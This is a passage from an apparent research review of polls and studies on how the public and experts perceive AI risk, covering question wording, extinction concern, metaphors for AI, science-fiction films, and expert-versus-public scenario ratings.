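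The Associated Press and NORC asked Americans what their government should try to achieve on AI. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Around half gave the same weight to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September did make respondents choose, and 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

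President Trump has opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Most Americans, at least when polled, evidently give more weight to the risk from AI than to the risk from China. But "human control" is an easy aim to support, since hardly anyone would oppose it and it could mean either stopping a runaway system or just having a person check a machine's decisions.

Americans want the government to act on AI, but about 4 in 10 trust neither party on the issue and 67% disapprove of Trump's handling of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota whom the AP interviewed, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He mentioned the film *Terminator* when discussing the larger danger and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

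Support for halting AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Public First offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% of respondents chose stopping until developers' systems can be evaluated for safety, while 47% chose slowing down. Many people who choose a pause when the only other option is continuing would probably accept a slowdown.

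### Rating AI alone, or picking the likeliest cause

YouGov first asked its much-quoted extinction question on 3 April 2023, days after an open letter from technology leaders called for a six-month pause in some AI research. YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

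Critics complained that the questions just before the one about AI causing human extinction had primed people by raising the idea of AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran the question again from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 citizens. It dropped or moved those earlier questions, asked first about human extinction from any cause, and let people answer that AI could not possibly cause it. One in ten chose that answer, but the share who were concerned was still 46%.

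The second poll also asked about eight other possible causes, and AI came fifth of the nine. Nuclear weapons and world war led with 66% each, followed by a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

That same month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, and only 4% picked AI. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 citizens could choose up to three causes from a list of 11, and 16% included AI.

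| What respondents had to do | AI | Nuclear weapons or nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Say how concerned they are about AI (YouGov, 3 April 2023) | 46% | Not asked |
| Say how concerned they are about each of nine causes (YouGov, 7–11 April 2023) | 46% | 66% |
| Choose up to three likeliest causes (YouGov, August 2025) | 16% | 55% |
| Choose the single likeliest cause (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) | 4% | 42% |

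These answers are consistent, because someone who is quite worried about AI but more worried about nuclear war belongs in the 46% and not in the 4%. When respondents can choose fewer threats, the share choosing AI falls proportionally far more than the share choosing nuclear war, so AI was often a second or fourth worry but rarely the main one. A newspaper could have reported either "nearly half fear extinction by AI" or "one in 25 think AI is the most likely cause" from polls in the same month.

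Setting a time limit also lowers the share of people who think extinction is likely. In YouGov's poll, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity at some point. When Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods, 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Its researchers also objected to the word "concerned" because it can describe how probable people think an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who feels calm and thinks extinction very unlikely but very bad might well choose "somewhat concerned".

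The autumn polls are therefore hard to compare with the older ones. Quinnipiac's 73% is 27 points above YouGov's 46%, but Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival and YouGov about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race. Some of the gap may be new alarm, but nobody can say how much.

### Agreement bias, prompting and salience

Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is the tendency to say yes regardless of what the question is. It is strongest when people are asked to agree or disagree with a statement, as in the poll on the CAIS statement. A "how concerned" question is less prone to this bias, but it still presents the danger as something a sensible person might worry about.

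YouGov asked how concerned people were about nine possible causes of the end of humanity. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and 10% were about all nine causes. If that 10% were simply agreeing with everything, the share concerned about AI would fall from 46% to 36%. This correction is crude, since some of them may sincerely fear all nine, and other people may agree too readily without agreeing with everything.

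YouGov first asked about human extinction in general, before naming any specific cause. Only 43% were concerned, fewer than later said they were concerned about extinction by AI. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that AI will end humanity also fears that humanity will end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general event that includes it. Naming AI seems to have created some of the concern that the question measured.

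Prompting matters for the same reason. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without giving them a list. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with about 17% who chose it from a list in a 2023 YouGov poll of Britons. Climate change was mentioned by 58% without a list and chosen by 38% with one, partly because nearly everyone in the unprompted survey gave three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too, but it was almost half lower without the list.

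Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone names it, or may think of it but keep quiet because they fear looking silly. The Australians who left AI out when describing national security in their own words, then ranked it first on a list, fit the first explanation. If embarrassment was part of the reason, the September warnings should have reduced it, since people can now cite senators and the head of Anthropic.

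Salience is how much an issue weighs in people's votes and daily choices. Rethink Priorities found in April 2023 that 72% of Americans worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues.

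Voters who thought extinction likely were only slightly, if at all, more likely than others to rank AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, while about 2% thought it likely and did. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). With rounding, the two shares could be equal.

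Some of that may be resignation like Theusch's. A voter who thinks no candidate can do anything about AI has no reason to rank it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly.

### How much changed in September

Pollsters had asked some questions since before the warnings, and the results barely changed. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The share was 71% in YouGov's early May poll (2026) and 64% in AP-NORC's October poll. The three pollsters used different answer options, so the differences between these figures mean little, but there is no sign of a jump after the warnings. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI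 to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Two random samples of about 1,300 people can differ by nearly four points by chance, so this is weak evidence of a change.

The clearest shift is in liberals' concern about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The warnings may explain only a small part of the rise, since the two polls were three years apart.

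Other polls also suggest that the parties are moving apart. In YouGov's poll of late May, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, AP-NORC found that only about half of Republicans said so, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll of 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In August 2025, when YouGov asked for the most likely causes of extinction, Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats did (18% to 12%). A likely explanation for the shift is that some voters follow their party's leaders, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. The Politico poll found a smaller gap, with 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters seeing at least a moderate risk of destruction.

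No pollster appears to have published a repeat of the September extinction questions in November, so it is too early to say whether the alarm lasted. The only precedent is the burst of publicity in 2023. YouGov asked 1,989 adults its question again on 20 November that year and found 43% concerned, three points fewer than in April. A year later, a survey of 1,110 adults described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* found 36% concerned. Concern had fallen by about ten points in 20 months. If it falls as slowly this time, a poll taken in November 2026 would hardly show the decline.

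### A danger understood, or a headline repeated

Landymore takes the September results to mean that the public believes what AI leaders are telling it, and some of the evidence supports this reading. People distinguish between dangers, putting nuclear war well above AI and AI well above aliens. They were still concerned when YouGov tried to remove the leading questions. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed. People also seem to have thought about the source of the warnings, since about half of the Politico sample judged the AI leaders sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

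Respondents may instead have repeated what had been on the news all week. The Politico poll began five days after Coxon resigned, and its question closely matched the coverage. If 17% of adults really thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain, one would expect AI to dominate their politics, but in June it was a top issue for only 6% of voters. People may also use any question about AI to express dislike of it. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* presents the Politico result largely as a reminder of how deeply people dislike AI.

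Using AI doesn't necessarily make people better judges of its dangers. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often feared that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), which reports a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, found that using AI raises people's confidence faster than their knowledge.

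A fair guess is that about a third of Americans have a lasting worry about extinction by AI, and that publicity and generous question wording account for the rest of the concern in polls. The 36% recorded in late 2024 came just after a presidential election, when the news was mostly about other things, so headlines can't explain all of the concern. But lasting concern doesn't imply understanding, since people can worry for years while picturing only a scene from *Terminator*.

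Reuters/Ipsos may already have evidence of whether the headlines raised concern. If the respondents who had missed the news about a slowdown were nearly as worried as the 69% who had followed it, the headlines can't have had much effect. People who follow the news differ in age and politics from people who don't, so interviewing the same respondents again in a month with little AI news would be even better. With new samples of about 1,300 people each, a pollster who kept Quinnipiac's exact wording would usually detect a fall from 73% to 68%.

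A pollster could measure agreement bias by giving half the sample a statement that AI threatens human survival and the other half a statement that it doesn't. If most people in each half agreed with their statement, the 73% would deserve much less weight. To test understanding, the pollster would need an open follow-up question, as in the security surveys. Experiments can measure the effect of a headline directly by showing warnings to some people and not others.

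The Argument can measure any change in salience by repeating its question about voters' top two issues. If the share naming AI has risen well above 6%, mostly among those who expect extinction, then belief in extinction has begun to affect what people want from politics.

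## The metaphors people use for AI and the risks they recognise

Rating scales measure how worried people are about AI, but much of what respondents picture comes from the pollsters' wording. In a free answer, respondents must supply the content themselves, so it is at least something they already had in mind.

Metaphors are especially useful because people who describe one thing as another tend to apply their expectations of the second to the first. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which participants who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city leaned towards rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a "beast" preying on the city leaned towards punishment. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes similar experiments with AI, in which researchers introduced a chatbot as, for example, a toddler or a trained professional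 and measured how warm and competent users found it. Those experiments show how a metaphor affects people, but not which one they would have chosen themselves.

### Collecting and sorting the metaphors

Cheng's team recruited 12,933 Americans, about 1,000 a month, between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Because of technical problems, they have data for 12 of the 16 months. Participants read the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The researchers discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, and about 11,800 metaphors remained.

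The paper's results are better read as describing younger, well-educated Americans, although it calls its sample nationally representative. According to its appendix, about two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly twice the national share. In the first month, people aged 65 and over made up 2.7% of the sample, though they are more than a fifth of American adults.

The researchers used a language model to convert each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering program then found 50 groups, which covered about 80% of the answers. The researchers merged these by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors". For example, they combined a group about chefs mixing ingredients with one about stringing ideas together into "synthesizer". They added a leftover answer to a metaphor if its numbers were close enough to the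 metaphor's average. About 90% of answers ended up in one of the 20.

The team then scored every answer for anthropomorphism, which means seeing human qualities in something that isn't human. A second language model estimated how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI" in the sentence, compared with "it":

*anthropomorphism = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")*

Suppose that for "AI is a teacher" the model gives "he" or "she" a 6% chance and "it" a 2% chance. The ratio is 3, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. Any score above zero counts as human-like. For "AI is a hammer" the chances might be 1% and 20%, which gives a score of about −3.

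The researchers measured warmth (seeming friendly and well-meaning) and competence using 6,180 words that earlier work had linked to high or low levels of each. They averaged the number lists for the warm words and subtracted the average for the cold words, which gave a direction from cold to warm. They scored each answer's warmth from −1 to 1 by how closely its own number list pointed in that direction, and they scored competence the same way.

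### Friendly metaphors with fears among them

No single metaphor dominated. The table gives the six commonest and four rarer ones.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
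| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% (57 people) | No clear change |

All 20 metaphors scored above zero on average for competence, and all except "thief" did so for warmth. Cheng and her co-authors conclude that Americans generally see AI as warm and competent. This can be consistent with polls in which half the country fears what AI will do to politics, because the question was about how AI works, and someone who fears a technology can still describe its workings in friendly terms.

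Grouping the answers by subject also hid some fears, because the program averaged frightening metaphors with kind ones and the result was warm. The "folklore" group has many fairy godmothers, but it also includes a participant who compared AI to the golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend, and expected it to turn on its creator. Another chose the Antichrist and predicted that AI would become "our overlord". The "future shaper" group includes both Edison's light bulb and a runaway train that might crash into towns and blow them up.

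Individual scores can be odd too. "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" both scored as warm, while a comparison with a "forever friend" scored as cold. Errors like these may cancel out over thousands of answers, but they make the warmth score a poor way to find the frightened minority. The paper doesn't report how many answers describe a catastrophe, but anyone could count them because the researchers have published the dataset.

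Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Some of the rise in human-like metaphors could have come from changes in the sample. White participants fell from 74% of the sample in the first month to 63% in the last, and non-white participants used such metaphors more often. But even if non-white participants had used them twice as often, the shift would have raised the overall share by only about 9%. Most of the change was probably real, and it happened as millions of people were starting to talk to chatbots.

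A more human picture of AI need not be more or less threatening. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, a system's ability to act on its own, from sentience, its ability to feel. Stories about AI usually combine the two, but loss of control requires only autonomy. A score based on "he", "she" and "it" can't distinguish them, so it can't show whether more people came to see AI as an actor with aims of its own.

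### Who trusts AI, and with which metaphors

Women trusted AI less than men did. Their metaphors portrayed it as less warm and less competent but more human-like, and they chose "robot" and "genie" more often. Non-white participants trusted AI more than white participants did and portrayed it as warmer, more competent and more human-like. "God" and "genie" were among their favourite metaphors. Participants older than about 37 also trusted AI more and were more likely to call it a friend, but the sample included so few pensioners that this finding mostly describes the middle-aged.

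Cheng and colleagues tested how well the metaphors predict trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Demographics and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the three scores raised it to 21%. For adoption, the figures were 10%, 13% and 18%. So a single sentence about AI helps predict a person's attitude, although about four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained.

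Of all the metaphors, "thief" had the strongest association with trust. With everything else held equal, people who used it scored 0.6 points lower on a five-point trust scale, while "god" and "brain" were associated with slightly higher trust. The data can't show whether the metaphor lowers trust or distrustful people choose it. Participants also wrote their metaphor before answering the trust questions, so calling AI a thief may have affected their answers.

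### "Tool", "thief" and "golem" put to the six questions

Much of this table is inferred from the ordinary meaning of the words, because few participants explained what their metaphor implies about danger. The table includes the golem because it is one of the few published answers that describe a catastrophe.

| | Tool | Thief | Golem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The person using it | AI, or the company behind it | AI |
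| With what aim? | The user's own | To profit from other people's work | Its maker's, until it rebels |
| By what route? | Misuse or carelessness | Copying writing and art, taking over jobs | Not stated |
| With what harm? | Whatever the user does with it | Lost income and credit | Destruction of its maker |
| After what warning signs? | Suspicious behaviour by the user | Imitations of one's own work | Not stated |
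| Who responds? | Police, employers, regulators | Courts and legislators | Not stated |

People who think of AI as a tool can easily recognise misuse. One participant compared it to a hammer, which can build or destroy, and people blame the user for the damage rather than the hammer. The natural response is to train users to be careful and punish malicious ones. But a hammer does nothing unless someone uses it, so the metaphor doesn't account for loss of control. It also fits systemic harm poorly, because many people can each use a tool sensibly and still collectively lose a skill.

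The "thief" metaphor casts AI as a culprit with a motive and a victim. It is the most complete of the three pictures, and the response is also familiar, because courts already deal with copying and legislatures with employment. But the only harm it covers is to people's work and livelihoods.

The golem is the metaphor with the largest harm and the least explanation. The participant went straight from a servant that obeys its maker to one that destroys him, without saying how it gets the means or why nobody stops it. The runaway train has the same gap. Both participants may have had an explanation they didn't give, because the question left little room for one and didn't ask about danger. Metaphors collected this way therefore can't show whether people can describe a causal route from today's AI to large-scale harm. Finding that out would take something like the mental-models interview, which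 includes follow-up questions.

A single metaphor also captures only a little of what a person thinks. Someone who writes "tool" may well worry a great deal about terrorists using chatbots. The same word can stand for different pictures, since the "robot" group includes both the Terminator and the machines that fill orders in Amazon's warehouses. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the programme of a research workshop, lists how far such answers can be compared as an open question.

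### Named risks and unlabelled scenarios

People may also know a risk by name but fail to spot it in practice. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, tested this on 139 people, nearly all of them students, recruited mainly at one private American university. Most were studying computer science or data science. They rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also rated how risky ten AI applications seemed and how willing they were to adopt each one. One application was a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits. The descriptions didn't name any risk.

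Concern averaged 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the scenarios. (The paper also gives 3.10 for the scenarios, but the ten separate averages support the lower figure.) Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk but 3.14 in the smart home scenario. Social inequality scored 3.55 when named but 2.43 when the scenario described software that adapts lessons to each pupil. The gap was smallest for bias in hiring, where it could have been due to chance, and for autonomous weapons, which scored 3.81 when named and 3.45 in the scenario, probably because the danger of an armed drone is obvious without a label.

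Yu and her co-authors conclude that students' knowledge of risks doesn't fully carry over to real situations. They may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because a label such as "privacy" covers everything from an eavesdropping speaker to a police state, while the scenario is one fairly mild case. A student can sensibly worry a lot about privacy in general and only a little about that case. It would have been more telling to show everyone the same scenarios and name the risk for only half of them.

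"General AI risks", the vaguest of the 12 labels, got the lowest average rating, 2.99. Misuse averaged 4.01, even though it is one of the general risks. YouGov found the same inconsistency when more people feared extinction by AI than extinction from any cause.

Technical training didn't help students notice risks in the scenarios. Computer science students rated the label "misuse" 4.33, compared with 3.30 among students from other fields. But they rated the scenario of a public surveillance system 2.88, while the other students rated it 3.74. Only 23 students came from other fields, so this is a hint at most. The study also provides little evidence about the largest harms, because none of its labels or scenarios included an AI system that escapes human control.

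### Four patterns of concern

Averages can also hide groups of people who worry in different ways. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, looked for such groups among 5,255 American adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. This sample is much better than the other two. They used six questions about concern over bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. Three more covered excitement about AI, trust in it and its regulation.

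Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. It also assumes that answers are independent within a group, so their probabilities can be multiplied. In the most worried group, for example, the chance of being "extremely concerned" was 0.944 for impersonation and 0.738 for job losses, so the chance of giving both answers is 0.944 × 0.738, or about 0.70. A program adjusts the group sizes and probabilities to fit the real answers as closely as possible.

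The researchers settled on four groups:

- Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%) were mostly "very concerned" about everything on the list, and about two-thirds wanted more regulation.
- Extreme Alarm (29.1%) were "extremely concerned" about everything.
- Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) were "somewhat concerned" about everything.
- AI Ambivalent (10.6%) gave scattered answers, often had little concern, and were the most excited about AI.

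Rafe and colleagues argue that these groups differ in kind, not just in how worried they are. Their figures give only modest support for this. Three of the four groups are defined mainly by the one point on the scale that each chose for all six concerns. No group worried about jobs but not privacy, or the reverse. The choice of four groups is also partly a judgement, because the fit kept improving up to seven, the most the researchers tried. And 26 of the 36 pairs of questions broke the assumption of independence.

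The alarmed group also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as worse problems than the Skeptics and the Ambivalent did. Some of their alarm about AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to worry, like that of the Australians who rated every threat higher. Age, sex, party and the other background factors explained very little about who belonged to which group, though men's odds of being Ambivalent rather than Pragmatist were about twice women's.

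None of the six concerns in the study was about loss of control or catastrophe, so it doesn't show how many of the 29% of Americans in the "Extreme Alarm" group expect a machine takeover.

### The machine enemy on film

Films are an obvious possible source of the public's picture of AI as a hostile machine. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of Americans had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

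There is much less evidence that these films make people afraid. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction and 13% mentioned some danger. Only 56 people (3%) wrote of a takeover or the end of the world, and 35 named the Terminator or Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in those films. People who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to mention dangers. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both dangers and benefits.

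The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict a change in support for AI. But it was associated with falling support among people who also talked about technology a lot, which might mean that films matter more when friends discuss them.

In a University of Delaware survey, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more AI development, against 55% of people who didn't watch the genre. This is most likely because people who enjoy technology also enjoy films about it. The political scientists Carpenter and Young, who studied films about killer robots, similarly concluded that such films may influence fans but have no measurable effect on everyone else.

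People can take a picture of AI from films without believing it. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 non-technical students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT was released and half after. They asked the students to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected. The bad futures were vivid and full of uprisings and machine dictators, while the good ones mostly involved robots doing household chores. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, and one said *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it.

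Yet most students thought the films were wildly exaggerated, and tended to place anything like them 100 or 200 years away. Students interviewed later drew less on films and more on their own use of AI, and talked more about misinformation and jobs. Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, but other people probably also distinguish between what they imagine and what they expect. That would explain how people can picture a machine enemy and still not think about it when they vote.

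Image theory left open whether anyone would apply the enemy image to software. These students could do so easily, at least in imagination, because films had given them an actor with great power and hostile aims. They seldom described how it would gain control. About a third gave a film title instead of a description, and one student's entire account of a terrible future was "Like the Matrix!" They assumed the interviewer would know the film, so they never explained how the machines came to be in charge.

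## How experts and the public rate the same AI scenarios

The Budapest students in Vicsek and Pinter's study could picture machines ruling the world, but the study included no experts, so it can't show how far experts and laypeople differ. The standard way to compare the two groups in risk research is to give them the same list of items and the same rating scales.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein wanted to know why people fear some technologies far out of proportion to the deaths they cause. They asked people to rate many hazards, from nuclear power to bicycles, on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills one person at a time or hundreds at once, and whether scientists understand it. This became known as the psychometric approach. An early study used 30 hazards and nine qualities.

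Many of these ratings rise and fall together. People who call a hazard uncontrollable, for example, tend to call it catastrophic too. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds such clusters and replaces each with a single score, much as a school might combine algebra and geometry marks into one mathematics mark. Slovic and his colleagues found that two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Dread combines qualities such as being uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and unfair in who gets hurt. Unfamiliarity combines being new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, and bicycles scored low on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

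Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th. Unlike the laypeople's rankings, the experts' followed expected deaths per year quite closely. The laypeople knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they were thinking of a year in which something went badly wrong.

Loss of control over AI would presumably score high on both factors, since it would be new, hard to see coming, worldwide and involuntary. A scam using a cloned voice would probably score much lower on dread, because it harms one household at a time and fraud is a crime the police already understand.

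### Why useful things seem safe

Among technologies in use, the riskier ones often bring greater benefits, because people accept a dangerous drug only if it does a lot of good. But people usually judge riskier technologies to be less beneficial. Slovic and Ali Alhakami traced this in 1994 to people's general feeling about a technology. If people like it, they judge its benefits high and its risks low, a shortcut called the affect heuristic ("affect" is the psychologists' word for feeling).

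In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested how judgments of risk and benefit affect each other by giving people information about only one of the two. Participants who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower afterwards, although they had learned nothing about its risks. The tendency to pair high benefits with low risks, and low benefits with high risks, was stronger when participants had to answer quickly. A person who enjoys using a chatbot may likewise play down the chance that it could help a terrorist, although their enjoyment has little to do with that risk.

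### Extinction, loneliness and driverless cars

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, in the preprint *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), borrowed the rating method to compare the German public with academic AI experts. *AI & Society* published the peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in April 2026, but the data date from early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The 119 experts and about 1,100 members of the public each rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, on six-point scales. The preprint's abstract gives the public sample as 1,110, but its tables and sample description give 1,100.

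Each scenario was a short phrase about what AI does in ten years' time, such as "destroys many jobs". Participants rated how likely it was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and its value, meaning whether it would be good or bad overall. They didn't rate dread or unfamiliarity, so their ratings don't show where AI falls on Slovic's map.

The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, experts rated the scenarios more likely than the public did (25 to 13), less risky (19 to 35), more useful (15 to −5) and less bad overall (−4 to −20). The averages hide large differences between scenarios:

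| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts / public | Personal risk: experts / public | Value: experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 / 26 | 18 / 40 | −48 / −44 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 / −11 | 27 / 51 | −23 / −37 |
| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | −63 / −47 |
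| independently drives cars | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |

The first three rows have the widest gaps in likelihood. Experts thought it much more likely than the public did that AI would improve people's health, favour certain groups of people and become humorous. Still, the two groups put the 71 scenarios in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value (1 would be a perfect match). Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, adds that both groups saw severe danger in criminals misusing AI and liked the idea of AI making medical diagnoses.

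On average, Germans thought it slightly less likely than not that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, or by about 2033. This scenario scored −20, which is the mildest of the three answers on the "will not happen" side. They thought it slightly more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI in that period, a scenario that scored 18.

Some of the public's numbers are strange. The destruction of humanity got a value of −43, milder than the −51 for AI that "supervises our private life". It also got a lower personal risk score than AI that "runs companies" (42 to 49). Hardly anyone can really believe this. Some participants may have misread the scales, answered in a hurry or expressed their general feeling about AI instead of judging the phrase in front of them. (In one passage, Brauner and his co-authors describe the public as more negative than experts about extinction, but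 their own table has it the other way round.)

Careless answers pull an average towards zero, so they may explain part of the gap in likelihood. If every attentive participant gave extinction the worst possible value, −100, and the careless ones averaged zero, then 43% of the public's answers and 81% of the experts' were attentive. Dividing the likelihood scores by these shares gives about −46 for the public and −94 for the experts. This correction is very crude, but it only reduces the gap from 56 points to 48, so most of the disagreement about how likely extinction is seems to be real.

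The expert averages for single scenarios are imprecise. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each one, and chance could easily move such an average by 20 points. The experts were also 78% male, with a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was 48% male, with a median age of 51. Women trusted AI less than men did in the study of metaphors, so some of the apparent effect of expertise could be due to sex or age. Also, 11 of the experts said they had only a basic knowledge of AI.

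The public sometimes rates harm from AI as less likely than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). Forecasters mostly expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The public may not have thought of these causes, which are less dramatic than a machine uprising.

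### Weighing risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also worked out how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit predict their ratings of value. They averaged each participant's 15 answers and fitted one equation to each group. On the scale from −100 to +100, the equations are:

*experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit*

*public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit*

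Benefit thus counts about three times as much as risk for experts (0.623 ÷ 0.195) and about twice as much for the public.

The public's judgement is more sensitive to perceived risk than the experts' is, but the difference only becomes noticeable when perceived risk is high. If an expert and a member of the public both give their scenarios an average of 40 for risk and 20 for benefit, the predicted value is about −5 for the expert (−10.1 − 7.8 + 12.5) and about −4 for the member of the public (−3.6 − 14.4 + 14.1). If both raise their risk rating to 80, the predicted value falls to about −13 for the expert and about −18 for the member of the public.

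The difference in weights therefore explains little of the gap between the public's and experts' average value ratings. With the public's average risk (34.7) and benefit (−5.2), the experts' equation predicts a value of −20, which is what the public actually gave. The average German is less keen on AI than the average expert because the German sees more risk and less benefit in it.

The affect heuristic may help explain those ratings. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among experts, so experts were more willing to rate something as both useful and dangerous. But part of both correlations comes from chance differences in which scenarios each person rated. Someone whose 15 scenarios were mostly harmful would report high risk and low benefit even without using the heuristic.

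### What AI researchers worry about most

A much larger study instead asked researchers to name a worry in their own words. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI and related subjects, and kept 4,260 completed questionnaires. The survey ran in June and July 2024, about a year after the CAIS statement on extinction and two years before the warnings of September 2026. One of its questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

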